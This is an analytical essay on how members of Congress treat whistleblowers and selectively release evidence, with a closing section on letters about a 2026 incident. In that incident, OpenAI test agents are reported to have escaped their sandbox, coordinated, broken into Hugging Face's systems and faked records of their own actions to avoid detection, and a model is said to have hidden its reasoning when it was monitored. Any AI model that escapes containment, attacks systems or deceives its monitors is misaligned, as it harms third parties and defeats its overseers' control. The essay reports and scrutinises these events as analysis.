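The complaint's Republican critics pointed out that the officer had talked to Democratic staff first and that Schiff had given a misleading account of this on television. They inferred that the complaint was a joint political project, and some concluded that Congress should disregard it. The inference was weak, because whistleblowers often ask congressional staff where to take a complaint, and the aide had given the ordinary advice. Yet Schiff's statement made a routine conversation look like something he wanted to hide,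 and the officer bore some of the consequences.

An employee of an AI company could suffer in the same way. She may give a senator's staff an accurate account and ask them to keep her name private, but the senator may still misdescribe the contact. The company can then attack the senator's honesty without answering her technical safety claim.

#### How much of the complaint did other evidence support?

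The officer had not heard the call and wrote that most of the complaint's information came from other officials, so it needed corroboration. Much of that came quickly. On 25 September the White House released its memorandum of the call, which showed Trump asking Zelensky for a "favor" and urging him to look into the Bidens. Alexander Vindman, a White House official who had listened to the call, testified that he found the request improper and reported it to a lawyer.

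In the complaint, the officer also mentioned that American security aid to Ukraine had been suspended, but did not know why. Later testimony and documents established that the White House had held back nearly $400 million. GAO concluded in January 2020 that this had broken a law limiting the president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved. Gordon Sondland, Trump's ambassador to the European Union, testified that he told a Ukrainian official the aid would probably not resume until Ukraine made a public statement about investigations.

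The officer appears to have got at least one detail wrong. The officer wrote in the complaint that a senior State Department official had listened to the call, but the department denied this. The main allegation was not affected, and the House no longer had to rely on the officer's word for it.

Good corroboration made it hard to deny what had been said on the call, but the parties still disagreed about what the conduct meant and whether a president should lose office for it. Trump's defenders pointed out that Ukraine received the aid without announcing an investigation. His critics replied that the White House released the aid only after learning of the complaint. No House Republican voted to impeach Trump, and Mitt Romney was the only Republican senator who voted to convict him, on one of the two charges.

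#### Grassley and Paul

Republican senators treated the officer very differently. On 1 October, while Trump was demanding to meet his accuser, Grassley said that the officer appeared to have followed the law and "ought to be heard out and protected". He urged colleagues to respect requests for confidentiality and warned politicians against using speculation about the complaint as a partisan weapon. He later voted to acquit Trump, which was consistent with his earlier position because a senator can protect a whistleblower from reprisal and still reject the conclusion that others draw from the disclosure.

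At a Trump rally in November 2019, Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, urged journalists to print the name of the person he believed to be the whistleblower. Two days later he blocked a Democratic request for the Senate to adopt by unanimous consent a resolution supporting whistleblower protections. During the impeachment trial he submitted a question containing the name, which Chief Justice John Roberts declined to read aloud. Paul then published the question, and on 4 February 2020 he spoke the name on the Senate floor.

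Paul argued that whistleblower law protects employees from dismissal but does not guarantee them anonymity, and that an accused president should be able to confront his accuser. He had a point about the law, which restricted what the inspector general could reveal but not what senators could say. His second argument was weaker, because by then the case against Trump rested on documents and named witnesses. The Speech or Debate Clause protected what Paul said in the Senate, and the House's later rule against exposing whistleblowers would not have applied to him as a senator.

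The difference between Grassley and Paul shows that the risk can vary within a party. Grassley, who had spent decades on whistleblower law and had a reputation to protect, took a position that was awkward for his party's president. Paul's conduct shows that a bipartisan statute can offer little protection against one determined senator. Democrats have also doubted whistleblowers who were inconvenient to them, as when they disputed the standing of FBI employees who complained to House Republicans in 2023.

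### Do voters care who is accused?

Polls suggest that partisans judge disclosures partly by whom they hurt. The Economist and YouGov asked Americans about WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, in 2013 and again in December 2016. In 2013, its best-known material was military and diplomatic files from Chelsea Manning, an Army private. Its net favourability among Republicans, meaning the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one, was −47. By December 2016, after it had published emails stolen from Democrats during the presidential campaign, that figure had risen to +27. Among Democrats, it had fallen from −3 to −28.

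The Republican swing of 74 points is too large to dismiss as noise, but WikiLeaks is a publisher rather than an employee reporting misconduct. The two sets of documents also differed, so someone who objected to the release of military secrets in 2013 might have thought, without contradiction, that campaign emails did less damage.

Pew Research Center found a similar reversal in views of surveillance by the National Security Agency. In January 2006, with George W. Bush as president, 75 per cent of Republicans and 37 per cent of Democrats called it acceptable. In June 2013, when Barack Obama was president and Edward Snowden had just revealed more of the agency's work, 52 per cent of Republicans and 64 per cent of Democrats did. The questions described different programmes, one of them without court approval, so the change cannot be attributed entirely to the president's party.

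Neither poll shows whether people would deny legal protection to a whistleblower who accused their own side. A better test would describe the same employee and the same evidence to everyone and vary only the party of the accused. Experiments on party cues address the related question of who is believed. Still, the polls make it unsafe to assume that people who approve of whistleblowers in general will approve of a particular one.

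### Does a company divide the parties less than a president does?

The Ukraine complaint threatened a president's hold on office about a year before an election. A warning about an AI company usually has lower stakes for either party. For the self-interested senator in the example, a disclosure that embarrasses a company might not harm his party, and he could gain by looking tough on a powerful industry. In 2024, Grassley and several Democrats pressed OpenAI over the same employment agreements, which supports this view. However, a contract that silences employees is easy for politicians of any party to criticize, whereas a claim that a company should delay a profitable model would probably meet more resistance.

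Opinions about AI also vary within each party. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation but that lawmakers disagreed even within their own party. The Republican Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal jointly pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). At a hearing two weeks later, Hawley called for companies to be liable for damage by their AI agents, while his fellow Republican Joni Ernst acknowledged the concerns but emphasised the technology's uses (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

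Accusing a company becomes more like accusing a president when the company has close ties to an administration or is feuding with one. Lau and colleagues report that Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September 2026 and blamed Democrats for public concern about AI. Later that month he signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of six technology companies. A warning that one of those companies had broken its promises would also be a criticism of his decision to rely on such promises. Republican legislators would then have some of the same reasons to doubt the whistleblower that they had in 2019.

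Hostility toward a company can also distort how a warning about it is received. The Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic is challenging the decision in court. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic and testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic told prospective investors that it expected "disproportionate government scrutiny", according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The agency had real incidents to investigate, including some that Anthropic had disclosed itself, so its interest need not be political. But Republicans might be unusually eager to hear a genuine warning from an Anthropic employee, and Democrats might suspect her of helping the administration punish a company it disliked.

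Two episodes from 2026 show that members do not always follow the president. In June the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and the Commerce Department rescinded the controls by the end of the month. In November, Trump pressed the board of the chipmaker Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, who had resigned over a scandal involving a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Republicans had the clearest reason to protect the president's ally, yet Brian Mast, a Republican committee chair, released records of the administration's chip export approvals, and Speaker Mike Johnson supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues.

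Both episodes concerned government decisions, and neither depended on a whistleblower's credibility, so they are only indirect evidence of how members would treat a whistleblower from an AI company. They do suggest that members are less loyal to a company with ties to a president than to the president himself.

Bipartisan cooperation can also end when power changes hands. After the November elections, Trahan began reworking the FRONTIER Act, an AI safety bill she had written with Obernolte, and Politico reported that she might advance it without him. Cosponsoring S. 1792 carries little political risk for a senator, since nobody yet knows whom the protected employees will accuse. An AI employee can learn more from how a senator has treated a whistleblower who accused the senator's own side. Grassley has such a record, but many of the bill's supporters may never have had to respond publicly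 to such a whistleblower.

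## How can a congressional office distort a disclosure by choosing what to release?

A legislator who defends a whistleblower can still mislead the public about what the whistleblower disclosed. In selective disclosure, an office releases some of the material it received and withholds the rest to support a conclusion. Every page it publishes may be genuine and every quotation accurate, which makes the distortion hard to detect and hard to sue over.

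### Four methods

The simplest method is selective quotation. An office that wants to embarrass the engineer's company can publish the manager's message without the repair memo, and an office that wants to defend the company can do the reverse. An office can just as easily leave out a number. "The model tried to reach the outside network three times" is true, but it sounds worse if the office omits that the attempts occurred over 200 runs. The demand for short, striking extracts encourages such omissions. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group quoted in Niskanen Center's *Investigating the investigators*, complained that congressional investigations increasingly seem designed to find "the sound bites that will produce attention".

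An office can also distort a disclosure through timing, even if it eventually publishes everything. If it releases the manager's message a week before an election and the repair memo a month later, many voters will have made up their minds after seeing only half the file. If it releases a long file the night before a vote, the company has little time to point out what the headlines missed. Delay can be innocent, because checking takes time, but outsiders usually can't tell whether an office waited to check the file or to gain an advantage.

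A congressional office that releases a misleading excerpt is less likely to be caught if it withholds the full file from the other party. The other party's staff are usually the people most likely to expose the excerpt because they have a motive to object, but they need the full file to show what was left out. Without it, they can only complain that the release looks one-sided.

The last method is for an aide to describe the file to a journalist who agrees not to identify the office. Readers then can't allow for the office's party interest, and the journalist may see only the pages the aide chose, or none at all. In December 2017, CNN reported that Donald Trump Jr. had received an email on 4 September 2016 offering access to documents that WikiLeaks had not yet published. Congressional investigators had the email, and CNN relied on two unnamed sources for its contents. The email was dated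 14 September, when the documents were already public, and a copy of it would have prevented the error. Nobody has publicly established who the sources were, and they may have made an honest mistake.

### How far can three true results mislead?

Suppose an office holds the results of eight tests of an AI model, and three are alarming. Each test independently has a 0.6 chance of giving an alarming result if the model is dangerous and a 0.3 chance if it is safe. A reader initially thinks the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe.

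Each alarming result multiplies the odds of danger by 0.6/0.3, or 2. Each reassuring result multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.571. A reader with the full file reaches odds of 2³ × 0.571⁵, or about 0.49 to 1, which is a 33 per cent probability of danger. She should be less worried than she was before reading it.

The office instead publishes only the three alarming results, and reports them accurately. A reader who thinks they are the only results reaches odds of danger of 2³, or 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89 per cent. An office with the opposite aim could publish three of the reassuring results, also accurately, and bring the same reader down to 16 per cent.

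A warier reader knows that the office had eight results and that it publishes exactly three alarming ones whenever it can. For her, the release shows only that at least three of the eight were alarming. To find how likely that was, she subtracts the chances of zero, one and two alarming results from 1:

- If the model is dangerous: 1 − (0.4⁸ + 8 × 0.6 × 0.4⁷ + 28 × 0.6² × 0.4⁶) = 0.950.
- If the model is safe: 1 − (0.7⁸ + 8 × 0.3 × 0.7⁷ + 28 × 0.3² × 0.7⁶) = 0.448.

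The odds of danger are 0.950/0.448, or 2.12 to 1, so she puts the probability at 68 per cent. Her caution helps, but her estimate is still about twice what the full file would justify.

Suppose all eight results were alarming. The full file would give odds of 2⁸, or 256 to 1, but the office's release would look the same as before.

| What the reader has | Three of eight alarming | Eight of eight alarming |
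|---|---|---|
| The full file | 33% | Over 99% |
| Three alarming results, taken as the whole file | 89% | 89% |
| Three alarming results, with the office's habit known | 68% | 68% |

An office that releases evidence selectively can make a weak warning look strong and lead readers to underrate a strong one. A whistleblower with overwhelming evidence has the most to lose from an office known for doing this, because sensible readers will discount her case as if it were marginal. Real tests also differ in importance, so an office can mislead readers even more by choosing the most vivid result rather than any alarming one.

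### What do members gain from damaging material?

A president's opponents have a reason to look for the accusing parts of a file, because hearings that allege misconduct lower a president's approval rating, while routine oversight apparently doesn't. The best evidence on this motive comes from *Investigating the President* (Kriner and Schickler, 2014), which identified 3,507 hearings between 1953 and 2006 about alleged misconduct in the executive branch. Kriner and Schickler estimated that 20 days of such hearings in a month, compared with none, lowered the president's approval rating by about 2.5 percentage points. They found no such effect for 9,761 oversight hearings that contained no explicit allegation of misconduct. Because unpopular presidents also attract more investigations, they used the number of days Congress sat each month to separate the effect of the hearings from the effect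 of unpopularity.

Kriner and Schickler also ran an experiment in April 2011, in which 1,167 people recruited online read a mock newspaper story about new greenhouse gas rules under President Obama. Some versions added a charge that his administration had abused its powers. Among people whose version had no charge, 48 per cent approved of Obama. Approval was 8 points lower when a Democratic Senate committee was investigating the charge and 5.5 points lower when a Republican House committee was, though the second difference could more easily be due to chance. When "some political observers" made the same charge, approval was 47 per cent. The sample was young and unrepresentative, so the exact sizes of these differences are unreliable, but the comparison suggests that an official investigation makes an accusation more damaging.

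Members use investigations more often against the other party. David Parker and Matthew Dull collected data on investigations from 1947 to 2004, a set that Kriner and Schickler put at 1,015 hearings. Government is divided when one party holds the White House and the other controls at least one chamber of Congress. Investigations were more frequent and longer under divided government, but only in the House, according to LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014). Parker and Dull's later study of House committees, *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* (2013), found that the more partisan committees were especially sensitive to divided government.

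Kriner (2009), in *Can Enhanced Oversight Repair "The Broken Branch"?*, tracked critical congressional hearings on the Iraq war over 62 months. His estimates imply that Congress held nearly three times as many per month after Democrats took control in 2007, or about twice as many after accounting for casualties and events in Iraq. In 2005, Henry Waxman, a Democrat, complained that the Republican-controlled Armed Services Committee had taken five hours of testimony on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, while House members had, by his count, spent 140 hours on whether President Clinton misused the White House Christmas card list.

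Elections seem to be part of the reason. *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection* (Lowande and Peck, 2015) studies the effect of the 17th Amendment, which in 1913 let voters choose senators instead of state governments doing so. Afterwards, the Senate became substantially more likely to investigate a president of the opposing party. The paper's abstract reports little evidence of a similar increase in the House, whose members had always faced voters.

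Other researchers are less pessimistic. David Mayhew, who pioneered this field, found that major investigations were spread about evenly between divided and unified government. Kriner replies that Mayhew's count missed large differences in how long and intense the investigations were. A study of 100 major investigations since 1945, published by Brookings (2016), concluded that divided government was not the main source of badly conducted ones. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) found that committees under unified government often direct oversight at agencies that share their views, and interpreted this as constructive work on policy.

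These researchers counted investigations and did not measure selective disclosure. A party can investigate its opponents eagerly and still publish everything it finds. Parker warned in *Divided government matters* (2010) that more investigation "need not imply better government", but his warning was about motives and is not evidence of selective disclosure.

The results may also not apply well to a private AI company. The main mechanism is damage to a president that hurts the president's party in elections, and a company doesn't run for office. The data also mostly exclude companies. *Tracking Oversight in the House in the 116th Congress* (Reynolds and Gode, 2020) counted 261 oversight hearings and 541 letters by House committees in 2019, but its rules would have excluded a hearing on data privacy at Facebook, Google and Twitter. It also excluded letters signed only by minority-party members,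 the kind an individual legislator is most likely to send about an AI warning.

The incentive is probably weaker against a company without ties to an administration, and overreaching is also risky for members. In *What can House Democrats accomplish with their new oversight and investigative powers?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018), Kriner and Schickler advised Democrats to weigh the gains from juicy headlines against the risk that voters would think investigators were serving their party.

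### The Nunes and Schiff memos

In February 2018, the two parties published rival accounts of the same secret file. The FBI had obtained a court's permission in October 2016 to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, and later renewed it three times. Its applications relied partly on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. Hillary Clinton's campaign and the Democratic National Committee had paid for his research through a law firm.

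Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee, led by its chair, Devin Nunes, released a four-page memo on 2 February. They wrote that Steele's reports were an essential part of the application and that the FBI had not told the court who paid for them. Before the release, the FBI publicly objected to "material omissions of fact" in the memo. The committee's Republicans had voted against publishing the Democrats' reply at the same time, and Trump initially refused to declassify it. The ten-page reply by Adam Schiff, then the committee's ranking member, was released with redactions on 24 February, so for three weeks the public could read only the Republican memo.

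Schiff pointed out that the Republican memo had left out a footnote in which the FBI told the court that the person who hired Steele was probably looking for information to discredit Trump's campaign. Nunes answered that a vague footnote did not amount to telling the court that Clinton's campaign and the Democratic Party had paid for the research. Both men had a point, because the court knew that the research probably had a political purpose but not who had paid for it. Readers of the Republican memo would have thought the court knew less than it did.

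The Democrats' account proved less accurate on the main question. They wrote that officials had not abused the process or omitted material information, and that the application made "narrow use" of Steele's material. In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's Inspector General, reported that Steele's reports had played a "central and essential role" in the decision to seek the wiretap. He found 17 significant errors or omissions across the four applications. For instance, the FBI had not told the court that Page had earlier been an approved contact of another American agency. The later applications also left out that Steele's main source had contradicted parts of the reports.

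Horowitz's findings supported only part of what Trump's supporters drew from the Republican memo. He found that the FBI had adequate grounds to open its wider investigation of the campaign, and he found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced that decision. Trump claimed the day after the memo's release that it "totally vindicates" him, although the Republicans had conceded in its last paragraph that a tip about a different adviser had started the investigation.

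In the Republicans' defence, they could not publish a classified file, so they had to summarise it. Schiff said in 2019 that he had been unaware of the abuses and would have criticised the FBI had he known. That excuses him for not listing errors in the FBI's internal records, but not for his confidence, since he could have written that the applications looked sound on the documents he had seen.

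Despite its partisan purpose, the Nunes memo was right that there were problems with the wiretap applications, but readers who took it as the whole story would have been misled about the investigation. Comparing the two memos would not have settled the matter. An inspector general with access to the FBI's own records needed nearly two years to do so. An AI company's logs may be as hard to reach as those records were, and no equivalent inspector general has power over the company.

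### The FBI witnesses of 2023

On 18 May 2023, three current and former FBI employees, Garret O'Boyle, Stephen Friend and Marcus Allen, testified to a House subcommittee chaired by Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican. They said the bureau had punished them for dissent, much of it about the investigation of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The day before, the FBI had told the subcommittee that it had revoked Friend's and Allen's security clearances over their conduct related to that investigation.

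In a staff report that March, before the hearing, Democrats argued that Jordan's witnesses O'Boyle, Friend and a third man were not legally whistleblowers, because they had disclosed disagreements with the FBI rather than evidence of wrongdoing. The report quoted the men's closed-door interviews to support this. Jordan's spokesman accused the Democrats of leaking cherry-picked testimony.

At the hearing, Democrats complained that Republicans had interviewed Allen without them and refused to share his testimony, so Democrats had to question him without knowing what he had already told Republicans. Jordan maintained that the minority had no right to what a whistleblower gave the majority.

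The Republicans' defence has some merit. A whistleblower may trust only one party, and the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds advises offices to get a source's consent before sharing material. The Democrats had also used earlier interviews to discredit the people interviewed. But confidentiality is a weak reason for hiding testimony from colleagues after the witness has agreed to appear on television under his own name. If Republicans feared that particular passages would expose someone else, they could have removed those passages and shared the rest.

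The argument over the word "whistleblower" did not help anyone find out whether the FBI had behaved badly, because a person's legal status does not determine whether their claims are true. The FBI restored Allen's clearance in 2024 and he received back pay, which suggests that he had a serious complaint about his treatment but does not confirm his side's wider claims about the bureau. An employee of an AI company could easily face the same dispute. Unless S. 1792 passes, a hostile legislator may be able to say truthfully that she is not a legally protected whistleblower, and leave the audience to conclude that her test results are worthless.

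### Erez Reuveni's disclosure

Critics of a 2025 disclosure complained mainly about its timing. The Justice Department fired Erez Reuveni, a senior immigration lawyer, in April after he conceded in court that the government had deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia by mistake. In a letter that became public on 24 June, Reuveni alleged that a senior official, Emil Bove, had told colleagues in March that they might have to ignore court orders blocking deportation flights, and had used an expletive about the courts. Bove, formerly one of Trump's personal lawyers, was by then a nominee for a federal appeals court, and his confirmation hearing took place the next day.

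Bove told the senators that he had never advised a department lawyer to violate a court order. His superior, Todd Blanche, called the allegations false, described Reuveni as a disgruntled former employee and objected that the allegations were published on the eve of the hearing. Blanche was right that one day gave Bove's supporters little time to investigate. But senators could question Bove under oath at the hearing, and information about his respect for courts would have been of little use to them after they had confirmed him.

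On 10 July, Democrats on the Senate Judiciary Committee released emails and text messages that Reuveni had supplied. In some, from March, he and a colleague alluded to the remark he attributed to Bove. These messages made it hard to argue that Reuveni had invented the remark after losing his job, though they did not establish exactly what Bove meant by it. Grassley argued that the material showed aggressive litigation rather than misconduct. The Senate confirmed Bove on 29 July by 50 votes to 49.

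The Democrats published these messages to defeat a nominee, so their purpose was partisan. It is harder to show that the release was misleading. Senators had the messages before they voted, and the Justice Department held the surrounding correspondence. If a missing email had changed the meaning of the texts, the department would have had a strong motive to release it, although its duty to keep legal advice confidential also gave it a reason not to.

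An AI company would be in a similar position. If an office published the manager's message alone, the company could release the repair memo the same afternoon. This limits how far an office can mislead by quoting selectively, and gives the company a good reason to keep complete records. A rebuttal works less well when the missing evidence is a trade secret, or when the public distrusts anything the company publishes in its own defence. It doesn't help if the office has suppressed evidence against the company, since the company won't volunteer it.

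### When is a selection fair?

Defenders of a congressional office can reply that all publishing involves selection. Few people would read thousands of pages of logs, and some pages might identify the engineer or show an attacker how to defeat a safeguard. The office also has to pick a release date, and most dates fall shortly before some important event in Washington. The party interest that shapes a release may also be the only reason anyone prepares it.

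The reply shows that omission alone is not distortion. A summary is fair if a reader who accepted it would keep roughly the same opinion after reading the whole file. It is a distortion if the missing material would change the reader's opinion and the office knew this or avoided finding out. The effect on the reader matters more than the motive, since honest staff in a hurry can write a misleading summary and a senator who wants to embarrass a company can publish an accurate one.

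In the example of the eight tests, the office could fairly print only the three alarming results if it added that it held eight and that the other five were reassuring. The reader could then work out the 33 per cent. The harm came from hiding the total and the rule for choosing, rather than from the length of the release. In the engineer's case, a fair one-page summary could open with the eleven days and the manager's message if it also gave the rate as 3 in 200 and mentioned the partial repair. If the office withheld logs for security reasons, it could describe their type and say whether they supported the claim.

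The public can't easily verify such a statement, because an office willing to hide five test results could also hide the fact that they exist. A second reader with the complete file could check it, especially one from a rival office, who would have a motive to look for mistakes.

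## How have members of each party used AI safety warnings?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, Republicans and Democrats wrote to the same AI company about the same events, often relying on the same published reports, which makes it possible to compare how members of each party used similar evidence. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible, and on 26 August OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, each published a report on the incident.

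### Who wrote to OpenAI?

One of the early letters came from both parties. On 31 July Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its Democratic ranking member, asked Sam Altman for a briefing. They were concerned that OpenAI's controls had failed and that the company had apparently not noticed in real time. But they set no deadline, proposed no law and wrote that "safety, security, and innovation must coexist" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They also wrote that safeguards against misuse of AI models can stop a victim's security staff from using the models to investigate an attack, a problem that Democrats did not mention in their later letters.

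Ten days later, Ramirez was one of 29 House Democrats who signed a much tougher letter led by Representative Greg Casar. They asked 23 questions, raised OpenAI's "potential negligence" and demanded that the company publish its logs, according to the text from Casar's office (2026). Ramirez had some new evidence by then, because the British government's AI Security Institute had disclosed two unsanctioned actions by OpenAI-powered agents in other tests. The change of co-signers probably mattered too, because a bipartisan letter can contain only what members of both parties are willing to sign.

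Three senators followed in September. Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation with a six-page letter on 9 September, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman the same day. On 10 September, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, made a narrower request on behalf of federal agencies, as ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports.

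| Office | Technical claims and their sources | Information sought | Remedy proposed | Left out or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley (Republican), 9 September | The agents coordinated on a large scale, and OpenAI let tests continue (METR's and OpenAI's reports). AI may kill everyone (Anthropic researchers' public posts). | Answers to 16 questions, a full timeline, logs, source code, internal communications and audit agreements | None in the reported passages, though he asked who would be liable | Who at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, and when |
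| Blumenthal (Democrat), 9 September | OpenAI restricted the outside audit, agents used public websites to coordinate, and a new model is harder to monitor (METR, news reports, an independent website, an online forum, posts on X). | Answers to seven questions, lists of incidents and websites, and the advice of OpenAI's safety committee | Mandatory independent audits | Whether anyone had confirmed the website findings |
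| Van Hollen (Democrat), 10 September | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face (no further source reported). | Information that would let federal cybersecurity agencies assess OpenAI's models | Immediate government access | Unclear from press accounts |
| Casar and colleagues (Democrats), 10 August, and Casar alone, 2 September | OpenAI took days to notice the breach, and about 1,200 agents coordinated (company statements, news reports, METR). | Public logs, answers to 23 questions, the task instructions and the agents' recorded reasoning | Hearings, a full investigation and federal rules | METR's judgement that the agents falsified records only on a small scale |

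### Were the technical claims accurate?

The figures for the size of the incident are well supported. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that METR found more than 1,200 agents exchanging unauthorised messages, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Casar gave almost the same numbers in his follow-up letter of 2 September.

The members were less consistent about how much data OpenAI had let the outside investigators see. In his letter, Senator Blumenthal cited The New York Times for the claim that OpenAI had allowed "only data on a single week" (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Casar wrote that the investigators could examine data from 26 June to 13 July, which is 18 days. MeriTalk reports that METR primarily examined 7 to 13 July, so the investigators may have had data for 18 days and concentrated on the last seven. In either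 case, the assessment excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Hawley, Blumenthal and Casar all complained about these limits, and they were right that the assessment was incomplete.

Casar was less fair in calling the investigators "hand-picked", which suggests that OpenAI chose people who would go easy on it. METR took no payment from OpenAI, and it brought in Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, who had publicly called for an investigation. Casar had a better point when he noted that the investigators had only six days of supervised access and could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis.

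Hawley made the most serious accusation, that OpenAI "knew" its agents were misbehaving and let the tests go on. METR's assessment does not establish this, because it did not determine when the company became aware. Casar's follow-up offers better support. He wrote that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and that the tests continued each time. But an automatic alert does not prove that a manager read or understood it. Hawley's charge is plausible, but only the internal communications he demanded could show who knew.

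Casar wrote that the agents had faked records of their own actions to avoid detection, but he did not say how often. According to MeriTalk, METR found successful fakes in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated and described what it found as small-scale. The omission is minor, since that figure would probably still alarm most readers.

Some of Blumenthal's evidence was weaker than his language. He wrote that agents may have abused "still more websites", citing a thread on Hacker News, a forum where anyone can post. He also wrote that OpenAI had disclosed that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was "less monitorable". Safety staff often rely on a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, to monitor what it is doing. He cited a post on X from the account of Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, who may have been relaying the company's own findings. Blumenthal reported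 "signs" that Astra hid its reasoning when it was aware of being monitored, but in his opening paragraph he called the model "more prone to deception".

Hawley also overstated a source. Axios quotes him as writing that three Anthropic researchers had publicly estimated a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI kills all human beings within the next decade. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) traces that figure to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation had prompted Hubinger's post, wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but Kapko quotes no probability from him. A third researcher may have given a probability. The estimate is a personal judgement about the future, which an investigation of the breach can neither confirm nor refute.

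Members of both parties made their evidence sound somewhat stronger than it was. Their errors all made OpenAI or AI in general look more dangerous, which helps any politician who wants attention for an investigation. None of the errors obviously favored either party.

### Did the parties want different things?

Hawley and Casar asked for many of the same facts, including a full timeline and the identity of every model involved. The members disagreed more about remedies, and not always along party lines. Blumenthal recommended audits of the kind "required in my Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act", which he and Hawley had introduced together in 2025. The act would require developers of advanced AI systems to give the Department of Energy information about those systems before release. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), published by Blumenthal's office, credits Hawley,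 but Blumenthal's letter to Altman does not.

By then, OpenAI was also asking Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). A Republican, a Democrat and the company under investigation were thus all asking for some form of binding rules, though they might well have disagreed about the details.

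Casar wanted to go much further. He agreed to sponsor in the House a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, announced in the week of Hawley's letter. The bill would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Casar had also linked the breach to economic concerns. On the day of his first letter to OpenAI, he and Ramirez led a group of members in asking Speaker Johnson for hearings with AI executives. They warned of risks to Americans' safety and the loss of millions of jobs, according to his office's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026).

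A few Democrats cited the breach in arguments about how the government should oversee AI. Maria Cantwell, the ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee, cited it at a hearing to argue that federal experts should lead the testing of advanced models. In an August statement from his office (2026), Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and his colleagues called it a "dramatic example" of the risks and criticised the Trump administration's case-by-case regulation of AI. This criticism is the clearest party difference in the group, because none of the reported passages of Hawley's letter blames the administration. Warner's complaint may still be correct, but a senator from the president's party has less reason to make it.

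Some of the contrast also arises because Hawley chaired a subcommittee while Democrats were in the minority in both chambers. Neither the number of Democratic letters nor the formality of Hawley's investigation shows which party cared more.

Representative Casar told both OpenAI and Anthropic, in identical words, that their "unwillingness" to provide information was "deeply concerning", according to his office. This makes it less likely that he was pursuing a grudge against OpenAI, though it also suggests that he was working from a template.

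### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. One of its reporters then named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," Casar said the same day, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. "What are they hiding?" OpenAI had not yet said who the researchers were, what information they had supposedly shared or with which organisation, so Casar had little basis for deciding who was right.

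OpenAI said an internal investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) report that the company denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The investigation followed a 1 September story about Astra's secret design in The Information, a technology news site. OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

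The researchers dispute this in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a long Wall Street Journal article. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak had been on the OpenAI team that worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and Greenblatt was helping METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had raised concerns internally about whether METR would get enough access.
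- Balesni had been promoting an agreement among AI companies to keep models' reasoning visible. He said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.
- Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, had opened one sensitive message by mistake and had reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem.

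Greenblatt denies giving any confidential information to The Information. The disappearing messages make both sides' accounts harder to check, because they could have hidden a leak and may also have destroyed the researchers' best evidence that there wasn't one. OpenAI could settle part of the dispute by publicly specifying what information it thinks the researchers mishandled, but it has not.

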